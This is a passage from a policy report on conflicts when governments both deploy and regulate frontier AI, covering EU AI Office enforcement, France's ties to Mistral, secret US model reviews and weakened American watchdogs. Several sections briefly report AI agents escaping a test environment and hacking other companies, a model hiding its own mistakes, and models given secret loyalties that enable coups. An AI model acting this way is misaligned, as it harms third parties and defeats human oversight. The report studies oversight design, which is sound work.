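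The Commission also spends heavily on the AI industry. In February 2025 it announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI investment, including a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, very large computing centres where European developers will be able to train frontier models. In October 2025 it published a strategy to get companies and public bodies to use more AI, and encouraged the public sector to buy European products.

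The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models only since August 2, 2026, a year after they began. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, lists the main powers by article:

- Article 91: demand documents and information from a developer
- Article 92: evaluate a model and, if necessary, require access to it
- Article 93: require a developer to fix a breach or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model
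- Article 101: impose fines

A fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission doesn't license models, so a developer can release one without waiting for approval. The Commission has opened channels for complaints from the public, for companies that build on someone else's model, and for whistleblowers.

The Commission's role in promoting AI could make it lenient towards a European developer or harsh towards an American competitor. A company treated harshly has some protection, because it can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice. Leniency is harder to correct, since few people would have both the evidence and the legal standing to challenge a decision not to investigate.

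### France, Mistral and the rules for general-purpose models

France's support for Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, is the clearest example of a government promoting a developer while negotiating that developer's legal duties. In November 2023, when the AI Act was close to agreement, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding duties for what are now called general-purpose models. They proposed codes of conduct instead, initially without penalties. Germany also had its own developer, Aleph Alpha.

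The three governments argued that the danger lies in how people use a model, so the law should regulate uses. They also worried that fixed compliance costs would hurt young European companies more than Google or Microsoft. The European Parliament wanted binding rules, partly because a small business that builds on a model can't inspect or repair faults deep inside it.

The final Act made the duties binding but eases them for developers that publish their models openly, as Mistral often does, unless a model poses systemic risk. Soon after the deal, President Macron complained that Europe might end up regulating things it no longer produced.

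France had interests on several sides of this argument. Its public investment bank, Bpifrance, had bought shares in Mistral. Cédric O, a former digital minister, advised the company and owned shares in it. In February 2024, weeks after member states approved the Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which included a small investment. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled, because they had heard that lighter rules would protect European independence.

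The French state later became a bigger customer of Mistral. France's public employment agency works with the company on tools for agency staff. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that lets the forces and several public research bodies use Mistral's models and services on infrastructure under French control.

The Fable 5 shutdown in June 2026 and the delay to British testing in September have strengthened the case for a European supplier, because an army has good reason not to depend on a model that a foreign government can withdraw. This supports buying from Mistral, but it doesn't show that Mistral's models need less testing.

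Mistral's chief executive signed a letter in July 2025 asking the EU to postpone parts of the AI Act for two years, but the company signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models that summer.

Suppose the AI Office found a serious flaw in a Mistral model that French soldiers used. France could lose as both an investor and a customer. It couldn't veto an order to withdraw the model, because the Commission makes that decision. That is an advantage over a system in which one government invests, buys and regulates. But France could still lobby the Commission, which also wants Mistral to succeed, or claim that the military version was a national security matter outside the AI Act.

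### First steps against developers

The Commission got its powers days after OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

On August 24 the AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On September 11 a Commission spokesman said that developers should "get their house in order" and mentioned recalls as an option in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October Euronews reported that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other companies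 (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but a laboratory test from which an agent escapes may not count as one.

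As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model. This isn't yet evidence of leniency, because four months is a short time for a new regulator with a small evaluation team. The focus on American companies doesn't show bias either, because their agents caused the incidents.

### The same tests for both

| | AISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head | the UK government | the European Commission |
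| Who sets the budget | the government, with Parliament's approval | the Commission, within a budget that member states and the European Parliament approve |
| Access to models | voluntary | the Commission can require it |
| What it must publish | nothing that a statute specifies | the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not its evaluations |
| What it can forbid | nothing | the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
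| Action against developers by early December 2026 | none, since it has no enforcement powers | information requests and a reported investigation |

Neither the head of AISI nor the head of the AI Office has the protection that a separate statute could give, such as a fixed term. Ministers changed AISI's name and remit in 2025 and its department in 2026 without passing a law, and they could do so again. The Commission could reorganise the AI Office just as easily, but the AI Act would still require the Commission to enforce its rules for general-purpose models.

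The Act also requires the Commission to evaluate by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers. The Office is part of the Commission, so the Commission will be judging its own staff. It must send the report to the European Parliament and the member states, though some of those states have their own AI developers to protect.

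## How much do the exemptions weaken frontier safety oversight?

State exemptions probably weaken frontier safety oversight moderately, mainly by making official safety verdicts harder to trust. The clearest harm so far comes from secrecy, because outsiders can't check how US agencies test or use the most capable models. There is much less evidence that governments are lenient with developers they depend on. Most of developers' legal safety duties still apply when a government exempts its own use of AI.

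### How much should an official verdict change your mind?

The credibility of a safety verdict is how much it should change an outsider's belief about whether the model is safe. It depends heavily on how often the tester passes unsafe models, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose an outsider thinks a new model is 80% likely to be safe, and safe models pass the government's test 95% of the time. If the tester is strict, 20% of unsafe models also pass. Out of 1,000 such models, 800 would be safe, and 760 of those would pass. Of the 200 unsafe models, 40 would pass. Since 760 of the 800 models that pass would be safe, a pass should raise the outsider's belief that the model is safe to 95%.

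Now suppose the tester's agency wants to use the models, and the tester passes 60% of the unsafe ones. Then 120 unsafe models pass along with the 760 safe ones, so the chance that an approved model is unsafe rises from 5% to nearly 14%.

| Tester (invented figures) | Unsafe models that pass | Belief that the model is safe after a pass | Belief after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20% | 95% | 20% |
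| Equally likely to be strict or lenient | 40% on average | about 90% | 25% |
| Lenient because it wants the model | 60% | about 86% | about 33% |
| Publishes no verdict | unknown | 80% | 80% |

A role conflict can do damage even when nobody acts on it, because an honest tester loses credibility if outsiders can't rule out that it is lenient. If outsiders think a strict tester might be lenient, it can raise their belief only to about 90%, even though its tests are as good as ever.

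A lenient tester would probably pass more safe models too. If it passed 99% of them, a fail would lower an outsider's belief that the model is safe to about 9%, which is lower than after a fail from the strict tester. So people should take a warning seriously when it comes from an agency that wanted the model, even if they discount that agency's approvals.

An unpublished verdict normally leaves the belief at 80%, unless failed models are barred from sale, in which case a model's release shows that it passed. Release doesn't show this under the American review, because on paper a developer can release a model whatever the testers find.

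### How lenient does a conflict of interest make a tester?

Nobody has measured this for AI, but researchers have measured it for factory pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who checked their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had an independent agency repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors more for accurate reports.

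Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the limit. The new rules cut false reports by 80%, and the plants responded by polluting less. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives rather than from a change in who did the audits.

The 29% is a share of all audits, including those of plants that met the limit, so a plant that broke the limit had an even higher chance of a false pass. But the figure doesn't transfer directly to AI, because the Gujarat auditors depended on the factories for their income, whereas a government tester keeps their salary whatever the result. The pressure on the tester comes from superiors who want the model, and may be weaker.

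### Four ways exemptions could do harm

Critics claim that state exemptions weaken oversight in four main ways. In each case, some effect is documented, and a more serious one is plausible but unproven.

| Claimed harm | What is documented | What is plausible but unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside examines state deployments | US security agencies use frontier models out of public view | a dangerous fault goes unnoticed for this reason |
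| Enforcement is lenient or selective | the Pentagon used a security power in a contract dispute | a government ignores a safety breach by a supplier it needs |
| Secrecy blocks checking | officials withhold the US review's rules and tests | secrecy has hidden a wrong verdict |
| Other states become less willing to accept limits | an international body rejected two NSA encryption methods | countries reject limits on AI because of the exemptions |

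### Deployments that nobody outside examines

In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, a summary of her 2025 book on secret government AI, University of Virginia law professor Ashley Deeks describes national security work as a black box to outsiders because most of it is secret. AI models are also black boxes, because even their developers can't fully explain why a model gave a particular answer. When an agency uses such a model for secret work, Congress and the courts can't see the decision, and the officials who made it can't fully explain it.

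Deeks argues that secrecy encourages carelessness and groupthink even among competent, well-meaning officials, and that outsiders with different goals help correct this.

In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025), Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, explains how the checks fail in practice. An agency's lawyers may be unable to trace the data a contractor used to train a model. Members of Congress may not know that a key intelligence report relied on AI, so they can't tell which mistakes to investigate.

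Deeks wants Congress to require reports on high-risk national security AI, under rules modelled partly on those for covert operations. Patel agrees this would be an improvement but points out that those rules suit separate, identifiable operations. An AI system that helps manage a battlefield may run continuously, so Congress would have to decide which of its thousands of outputs should be reported.

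Some evidence suggests that security agencies test their tools less carefully when few people are watching. In 2017 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security criticised five trials of social media screening for not measuring whether the screening worked, according to Just Security's *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations*. However, these trials predate today's frontier models, and an internal watchdog found the problem and made it public, which shows that internal oversight sometimes catches such failures.

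For frontier models, the main harm from the exemptions may be lost information. If an intelligence agency noticed that a model hides its own mistakes during long tasks, hospitals and banks that use the same model would want to know. But the agency might classify the finding because it reveals what analysts were working on. The developer might not hear about it either, just as Anthropic's chief executive didn't know what role Claude had played in the strike on Minab.

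Deeks hopes that technology companies and foreign allies can provide some of the missing scrutiny. Patel doubted in 2025 that companies would, since they were pressing the government to adopt more AI. Anthropic later did try to set limits but lost the Pentagon's business over them.

### When the state's own use is the danger

Frontier oversight usually treats the state as the protector, and criminals, careless companies or the models themselves as the threat. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that the leaders of a state or an AI company could be the threat.

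Anyone who seizes power illegally needs help from many people, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, for example, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate.

Davidson and his co-authors identify three developments that would make this more likely:

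- AI systems that replace human staff and obey the head of an institution personally, rather than the law
- secret loyalties, which someone with access to a model's training could build in and which tests might miss
- exclusive access by a few people to the best AI for tasks such as planning strategy, designing weapons or hacking

If this is right, exemptions for military and intelligence AI remove outside scrutiny from the uses that need it most. The usual safety tests wouldn't replace that scrutiny. A test of hacking skill can't show whom a model would obey in a constitutional crisis, and a model that the military has tuned to refuse less might also refuse fewer illegal orders. An any-lawful-use clause formally forbids such orders, but a president attempting a coup would claim to be acting lawfully.

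The argument that AI could enable a coup depends on how completely AI can replace people. Armies and police forces still consist mostly of humans, and a leader who controlled only software would need them to hold buildings and make arrests. The argument also depends on how long a small group could keep better AI than everyone else. That lead would be hard to keep if competitors catch up within months. No one has yet carried out such a coup, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the risk. But a successful coup might be impossible to reverse, which is a good reason to prepare before one happens.

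The argument is compatible with governments using AI. Davidson and his co-authors want developers and governments to train models to refuse to help with coups, check them for hidden loyalties, and share access among several institutions. A legislature or court with good AI of its own could better resist a president who misused AI.

### Lenient or selective enforcement

Leniency towards a frontier developer would differ from any leniency towards public power plants and hospitals, because the developer is a private supplier that the government needs. There appears to be no public case of a government overlooking a developer's safety breach because it needed that developer.

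This is weak reassurance, because such leniency would be hard to detect. The natural test is to compare how officials treat suppliers and other developers after similar incidents, but the United States has only a few frontier developers, and most of them sell or have sold to the Pentagon. Officials may also settle a problem privately with a supplier, in which case outsiders would see neither the breach nor the response.

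There is better evidence that governments are selectively harsh with AI companies than that they are selectively lenient. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk over a dispute about how the Pentagon could use Claude, so the government used a security power while it was negotiating as a customer.

This could discourage developers from telling the government about problems with their models, because an agency could use the information against them in a later negotiation. So far the effect doesn't seem large. By December 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had told the government about the weaknesses they had found in cryptography, even though Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court.

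### Secrecy that blocks checking

Secrecy is the best-documented of the four harms. Officials keep the NSA-led review's tests and rules secret, and the Commerce Department's testers seem to have published little about new American models since June. For outsiders, most of the government's verdicts on these models are in the bottom row of the credibility table.

Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Congress in June that two kinds of secrecy add up: the company keeps its training data and methods private, and the agency classifies how it uses the model (*Statement of Matthew Guariglia*, 2026). Someone who sues over an AI-assisted decision may then be unable to get evidence from either.

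Guariglia also argues that AI is making it less useful for agencies to keep software flaws secret for spying. When finding a flaw took a rare expert months, an agency could hope that nobody else would find the same one. As AI makes flaws easier to find, other people are more likely to discover the one the agency is hiding, so the agency gains less from secrecy and the public gains more from a quick fix.

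Some secrecy protects the public, since published test questions could help attackers and let developers train models to pass the tests. Publishing only the result can also do harm, because criminals who read that a model on sale is unusually good at hacking will know which one to try.

But outsiders can judge a test result without seeing the questions. In the invented example, they need to know only whether the model passed and how often the test misclassifies safe and unsafe models. Officials could estimate those error rates by running the test on models with known faults, and could publish the rates without revealing any questions. If publishing a failure would help attackers, officials could wait until the developer had fixed the problem, as security researchers often do with software flaws.

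The United States already publishes more about secret work than its agencies once thought possible. Congress requires officials to consider declassifying important opinions of the court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance. Patel notes that the published opinions, though partly redacted, have shown the public how some programmes work and whether agencies followed the rules. A legal opinion is probably easier to redact than a technical test, but the precedent undermines any claim that officials must keep everything secret.

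### Would other countries still accept limits?

Encryption again provides the clearest evidence that a role conflict can reduce a government's influence abroad. In 2013 the NSA published two encryption methods, Simon and Speck, for small devices with little computing power. It wanted the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to approve them because approval would make companies that sell to the US government more likely to use them, according to Reuters' *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight*.

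Documents leaked by Edward Snowden had shown that the NSA sought money to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. More than a dozen of the experts involved in ISO's approval process for two NSA encryption algorithms worried about what would happen if the agency could crack them (Schneier, *ISO Rejects NSA Encryption Algorithms*). The NSA replied that it firmly believed the algorithms were secure. ISO rejected both in 2018.

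In *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO*, Schneier (2018) doubted that either algorithm had a hidden weakness. If he was right, the ISO rejected two sound algorithms partly because of the NSA's reputation as a spy agency. But a reader of his blog quoted a report that NSA officials had also refused to provide the usual technical information, which would be a good reason to reject any proposal.

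ISO could reject the NSA's Simon and Speck ciphers without losing much because other encryption methods were available. A country that rejects a limit on AI, however, is usually protecting its own freedom to build or use the technology, and its government might object to American exemptions as a convenient excuse for rejecting the limit.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how rivalry can lead governments to drop AI safeguards. Each government fears that a competitor will dominate AI, so it deregulates to move faster, and its rivals do the same until all of them are less safe. Abiri argues that any lead wouldn't last anyway, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Military exemptions could add to the problem, since a government that can't see its rival's systems may assume the worst about them. This mechanism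 is plausible, but Abiri doesn't measure how much exemptions contribute to it.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 suggests that countries can accept limits despite large military exemptions. It lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and bars its other members from acquiring them, yet nearly every country has joined. When some non-nuclear countries complained that only they would face inspections, the United States offered in 1967 to open its civilian nuclear facilities to international inspectors, except those important to national security. The treaty also promised help with peaceful nuclear technology, so countries that agreed not to acquire weapons got something in return.

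### Does the public trust governments to oversee AI?

People in many countries trust their own government to regulate AI more than they trust the United States or China. Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* reports that a median of 55% across 25 countries trust their own country to do this, with national figures ranging from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. In Pew's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), the medians are 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

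How much people trust a power to regulate AI partly reflects how they feel about that power in general. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. The EU's lead in trust may therefore not be due only to its having a binding law and no spy agency that tests models.

Party loyalty has a similar effect inside the United States. The share of adults with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 62% in 2024 to 67% in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). It rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, which probably explains much more of the change than any exemption does.

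Americans seem to want someone other than the government to test AI systems. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72% of respondents to a Gallup survey said independent experts should test the systems before release, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for the companies. Respondents could choose more than one.

In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June survey, 89% of respondents supported independent review of the most powerful AI systems and 80% supported federal power to block a risky one. The published answers include no neutral option, which probably made support look higher. When asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic and 56% said they didn't know enough to say.

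These surveys show that many Americans would doubt an official verdict, but not whether they would doubt it because the government both uses and regulates AI, since none of the surveys included a question about that.

### Does using AI make a government a better overseer?

Supporters of the double role argue that officials learn to regulate AI by using it. The NSA's experience with hacking is one example. Anyone who relies on a model every day may also find faults that a short test would miss. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Deeks herself accepts that the United States and its allies will need AI to respond to cyberattacks faster than humans can.

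Operational experience is valuable for testing, but Britain's AISI draws on GCHQ's knowledge of attackers, which suggests that an overseer can learn from agencies that use AI without running intelligence operations itself. However, Patel warns that splitting the two duties of agencies' chief AI officers, who both promote AI and oversee its risks, could leave the overseers cut off from daily work and easy to ignore.

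Another argument for letting a government both use and regulate AI is that it has a strong reason to make sure the models it depends on work. This is persuasive for faults that would hurt the government itself, such as a model leaking secrets or escaping human control. In the invented example, military testers might pass even fewer models with those faults than a civilian tester would.

But government users have less reason to be strict about harm to outsiders, and they can neglect even their own safety, as the Nimrod crash showed. Their verdicts are therefore more trustworthy on some risks than on others, which a single pass or fail would not show.

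### Which duties do the exemptions leave in place?

Exempting a government's use of AI does not necessarily exempt the company that built the model. Even if the Pentagon is a customer, California's frontier law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of their own models.

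The law's two exemptions for federal work narrow it. One, which a California Assembly analysis lists among the amendments to the bill, excludes lawful federal activity. Under the other, a developer that gives a model to the government mainly for evaluation hasn't "deployed" it, so the developer doesn't have to publish a safety report at that point. That is sensible for a real test, but it would be a loophole if the agency kept the model and used it.

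Oversight could also weaken through changes to incident reporting. California can accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least equivalent, even if the state never receives the reports. If it did, the federal government could be both a user of a model and the only government that receives reports of its failures. California would first have to agree to the arrangement, so this is a future risk.

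Many of the law's other weaknesses are unrelated to the state's use of AI. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it misses dangerous models trained with fewer. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the public will get only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies with billions in revenue.

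Frontier testing is voluntary in the United States and Britain, and it would remain voluntary in the United States even if the country abolished all its state exemptions. In the EU, the military exclusion may not cover general-purpose models at all. The exemptions weaken oversight most where the government's own use is the main danger, because a developer can meet all its duties without anyone outside learning what the state did with the model.

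## Which arrangements keep the user and the overseer apart?

No existing arrangement keeps the two roles fully apart. Britain's system for approving surveillance warrants comes closest, because a judge can block a warrant that a minister wants, and the government can't easily dismiss the judge. But it controls how agencies obtain data much more than what their AI does with it. The United States had several watchdogs with access to secret files, but in January 2025 President Trump dismissed many of the people who ran them, and the Supreme Court has since strengthened his power to dismiss regulators.

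Four tests make the arrangements easier to compare:

- Can the overseer see secret material? If not, it depends on what the agency chooses to reveal.
- Can it publish? Otherwise the public has to take its work on trust.
- Can it stop a use? An overseer that can only recommend needs someone else to act.
- Can it survive the displeasure of the government it checks? Officials may avoid unwelcome findings if the government can dismiss them or cut their budget.

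These aims can conflict. An intelligence agency will share secrets more readily with an overseer that publishes little.

### Britain's double lock

If MI5 wants to intercept a suspect's calls, a minister must first decide that a warrant is necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, then reviews that decision. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the warrant normally can't take effect until both agree, a rule known as the "double lock". If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the commissioners, to decide. In an emergency the agency can start immediately, but a commissioner must review the warrant within three working days and, if they refuse it, can order the agency to destroy what it collected.

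The commissioners check the minister's reasoning, as a court would, and don't decide afresh whether they would have issued the warrant. They refuse very few warrants, but the refusal rate can't show whether this is because agencies prepare careful applications, knowing a judge will read them, or because the judges defer to ministers on security.

The prime minister appoints commissioners for renewable three-year terms, on the recommendation of senior judges and the justice minister. Removing one early takes a vote by both houses of Parliament, except in cases such as bankruptcy or imprisonment. The government still has some influence, because the Home Office provides the commissioners' staff and budget. The prime minister can also cut passages from the annual report if publishing them would harm national security.

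Even a strong overseer can approve the wrong things if the agency misleads it. In 2019 it emerged that MI5 had been storing intercepted data without the safeguards the law required. Adrian Fulford, then the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, concluded that what MI5 had told the judges was impossible to reconcile with what it had long known. He required more evidence about MI5's data handling before commissioners approved further warrants. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that MI5 had broken the law for years and that the Home Office had failed to make adequate enquiries. The minister's half of the double lock therefore added little protection against this failure.

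The act doesn't require a separate warrant for using AI. An agency that lawfully holds a set of messages can usually analyse them with a new model without asking a judge again, as long as it stays within the original warrant. A warrant that a judge approved when analysts read messages one by one may therefore permit a much more intrusive search later.

Parliament loosened the rules for some training data in 2024. The agencies had argued that they needed large datasets to develop AI, and that the existing warrants were too slow for material such as news articles, in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. A judicial commissioner can now approve a category of such datasets for a year, and the agency then decides whether a particular dataset belongs in it. This is sensible for an online encyclopedia, but it returns part of the commissioner's role to the agency that wants the data.

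The commissioner has a panel of technical advisers, and inspectors can ask how an agency's AI tools work. The commissioner's public reports appear to contain few specific findings about AI, so outsiders can't tell whether inspectors have found serious problems.

### The US privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews US counterterrorism programmes. Its members can read classified files but can only advise the president and Congress. Their advice has sometimes mattered. In 2014 the board concluded that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records had no proper legal basis and had not made a concrete difference in any counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Congress ended the programme the next year.

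In January 2025 Trump forced out the board's three Democrats. That left Beth Williams, a Republican, as the only member of a board that normally has five and needs three to conduct oversight. Two of the Democrats sued, and Judge Reggie Walton ruled in their favour in May 2025. He wrote that unlimited power to dismiss members would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*.

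An appeals court put his ruling on hold six weeks later. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), the D.C. Circuit reasoned that Congress must clearly state any limit on the president's power to remove officials, and that the board's statute contains no such limit. Courts have occasionally inferred such a limit for bodies that decide legal cases, but the board only analyses and advises. Its lack of power over agencies therefore left its members less protected from removal. The case was still undecided in mid-November 2026, when the Brennan Center published *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026).

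The removals changed what the board publishes. In 2023 it split 3–2 over Section 702, the law on collecting foreigners' communications. The majority wanted a court to approve searches of that data for information about Americans, and Williams dissented. In April 2026, when Williams was the only member left, the board's staff published a report that largely praised the programme, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). FBI searches for Americans' information had fallen from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025, and the staff warned that the FBI could miss threats if it searched too little.

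The staff may be right. A spokesperson also pointed out that the full board adopted the rules for such reports in October 2024, before the removals. But readers can't know whether a full board would have agreed. Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union said the report should not be taken seriously, because it came from a single member who put supporting the administration first.

A court can struggle to make its findings public. The law sets a deadline for officials to declassify important opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, reported in September that the deadline for one opinion had passed almost two weeks earlier. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, argued in late October that the administration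 was breaking the law to hide its misuse of Section 702. A duty to publish is therefore weak if the agency under criticism controls the release.

### The dismissed inspectors general

Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct from inside US agencies and report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. They have broad access to records, but they can't order an agency to stop using a system. The defense secretary can also block a Pentagon investigation that involves sensitive intelligence or operational plans, but must then tell Congress why.

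On his fifth day in office in 2025, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal, and he gave neither. The White House called the inspectors "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", and government lawyers argued that the limits on removal were unconstitutional. Eight of the 17 sued, including Robert Storch, the Pentagon's inspector general, who had earlier held the same job at the NSA.

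Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025 that Trump had obviously broken the law by firing the watchdogs but refused to reinstate them, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025). She reasoned that he could dismiss them again after giving 30 days' notice. She postponed a decision on back pay, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* page lists the case as ongoing.

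A president also influences inspectors general by choosing their replacements. The Senate confirmed Cheryl Mason as inspector general for veterans' affairs, although she had been a senior adviser to the secretary she would investigate. At the Education Department, Trump replaced the acting inspector general, who had told Congress that officials were obstructing an investigation. Government Executive doesn't establish that this was why he replaced the inspector, but other acting inspectors could reasonably see it as a warning.

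### What the Supreme Court decided about dismissals

The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* limits how independent a future US regulator of AI could be. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. A statute allowed him to dismiss her only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he claimed none of these. On June 29, 2026, the court ruled 6–3 that the restriction was unconstitutional and overruled the 1935 precedent that had supported it.

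Chief Justice John Roberts argued that when officials answer to the president, voters know whom to blame for bad decisions. He added that agencies shielded from the president are still subject to politics, because they tend to depend more on Congress. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in her dissent that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that the ruling unsettled more than a century of practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

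In the court's view, an agency exercises executive power when it makes binding rules for companies, decides cases against them or sues them. An AI regulator that could fine a developer or forbid a release would almost certainly exercise such power, so the president could dismiss its leaders over an unwelcome decision. Congress could still divide AI duties between two agencies, as it did with the Atomic Energy Commission's duties, but the president would probably control the leaders of both.

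The ruling left some room for independence. On the same day, the court upheld protections for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because of its distinct history. The court also said that powers to investigate and inform may only help Congress legislate, and it didn't decide whether officials with only those powers must be removable by the president. A US overseer can therefore probably have either strong protection from the president or power over companies, but not both.

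Lower-ranking testers might have more protection. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) reports that a district judge upheld limits on removing officials who work under another appointed official, though this is only one early ruling. Civil servants who lose their jobs can also appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, but its independence has weakened. The day after the Slaughter ruling, the Supreme Court refused to review a board member's dismissal, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*.

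The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could instead require a minimum number of members, or a supermajority, before a commission acts. This would make it harder for a president's allies to act alone. But a president who can dismiss members can disable a board by leaving it without a quorum, as the privacy board shows.

### Exemptions that expire

A law could replace permanent exemptions for whole agencies with temporary exemptions that each excuse one system from one duty. Suppose an intelligence agency wants a model to translate intercepted messages. An overseer with security clearance could excuse the agency from listing the model in a public register, since the entry might alert the agency's targets, but still require the agency to test the translations for errors. The exemption would end after a year. If the agency wanted to use the same model to choose whom to watch,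 it would have to apply again.

Delay is the most serious problem. Agencies may need a tool within hours, and developers update models so often that applications could overwhelm the overseer. A procedure like Britain's urgent warrants could handle the urgent cases, since it lets the agency act immediately and has a judge review the decision within days. The number of applications is harder to manage. Approving categories of similar systems would help, but a category that is too broad becomes a general exemption again. Renewals could also become routine unless the agency had to report the errors it had found since the last approval.

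De Mooy also proposes time limits for the government's review of frontier models. If the review period ended without a decision, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and explained why. Slow testing could allow the release of a dangerous model, but officials could use the exception to stop it. The time limit would prevent officials from blocking a release indefinitely without taking responsibility for the decision.

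De Mooy also wants a public log of extensions and waivers. Each time officials failed to report on a review, they would have to notify Congress or an inspector general. If they kept failing, their authority would lapse until Congress renewed it. Notifying Congress looks safer after the 2025 dismissals of inspectors general.

### A public standard with a secret annex

Tillipman accepts that test questions should stay secret but argues that the standard behind them should be public. She would put CAISI in charge of a published method for testing frontier models, and accredited outside assessors would apply it. The NSA would contribute classified threat information in a separate annex, but its director would no longer decide alone which models need special handling.

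The design would let developers, Congress and courts understand what a verdict means without seeing the most sensitive details. It would also spread the work. Tillipman offers this in reply to the worry that one institution with early access to every frontier model would be an attractive target for thieves and industry influence.

Outside assessors can also be captured. If developers choose and pay them, an assessor who fails a model may lose the next contract. Drawing on the Gujarat pollution experiment, an AI testing programme could assign the assessors itself, pay them from a levy on developers and recheck some of their results. Finding enough assessors would be harder, because few people have the skills and many of them hope to work for a developer.

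More assessors could also mean more leaks. Assessors could reduce this risk by testing a model on the developer's own secure computers, without copying it. But only assessors with security clearance could use the NSA's annex, and the government, which decides who gets clearance, could quietly exclude an assessor whose findings it disliked.

CAISI itself isn't neutral. In March 2026 it agreed to help the government's central purchasing agency evaluate models for USAi, a platform where federal agencies try out and adopt AI. The office would set the safety standard while helping its own government choose what to buy. It also answers to the commerce secretary, and the White House interrupted its public reports in June. Tillipman acknowledges that CAISI needs more money and a statutory basis. A legal duty to publish would help most, though the dispute over the surveillance court's opinion shows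 that officials may miss even a statutory deadline.

### Auditors who answer to the legislature

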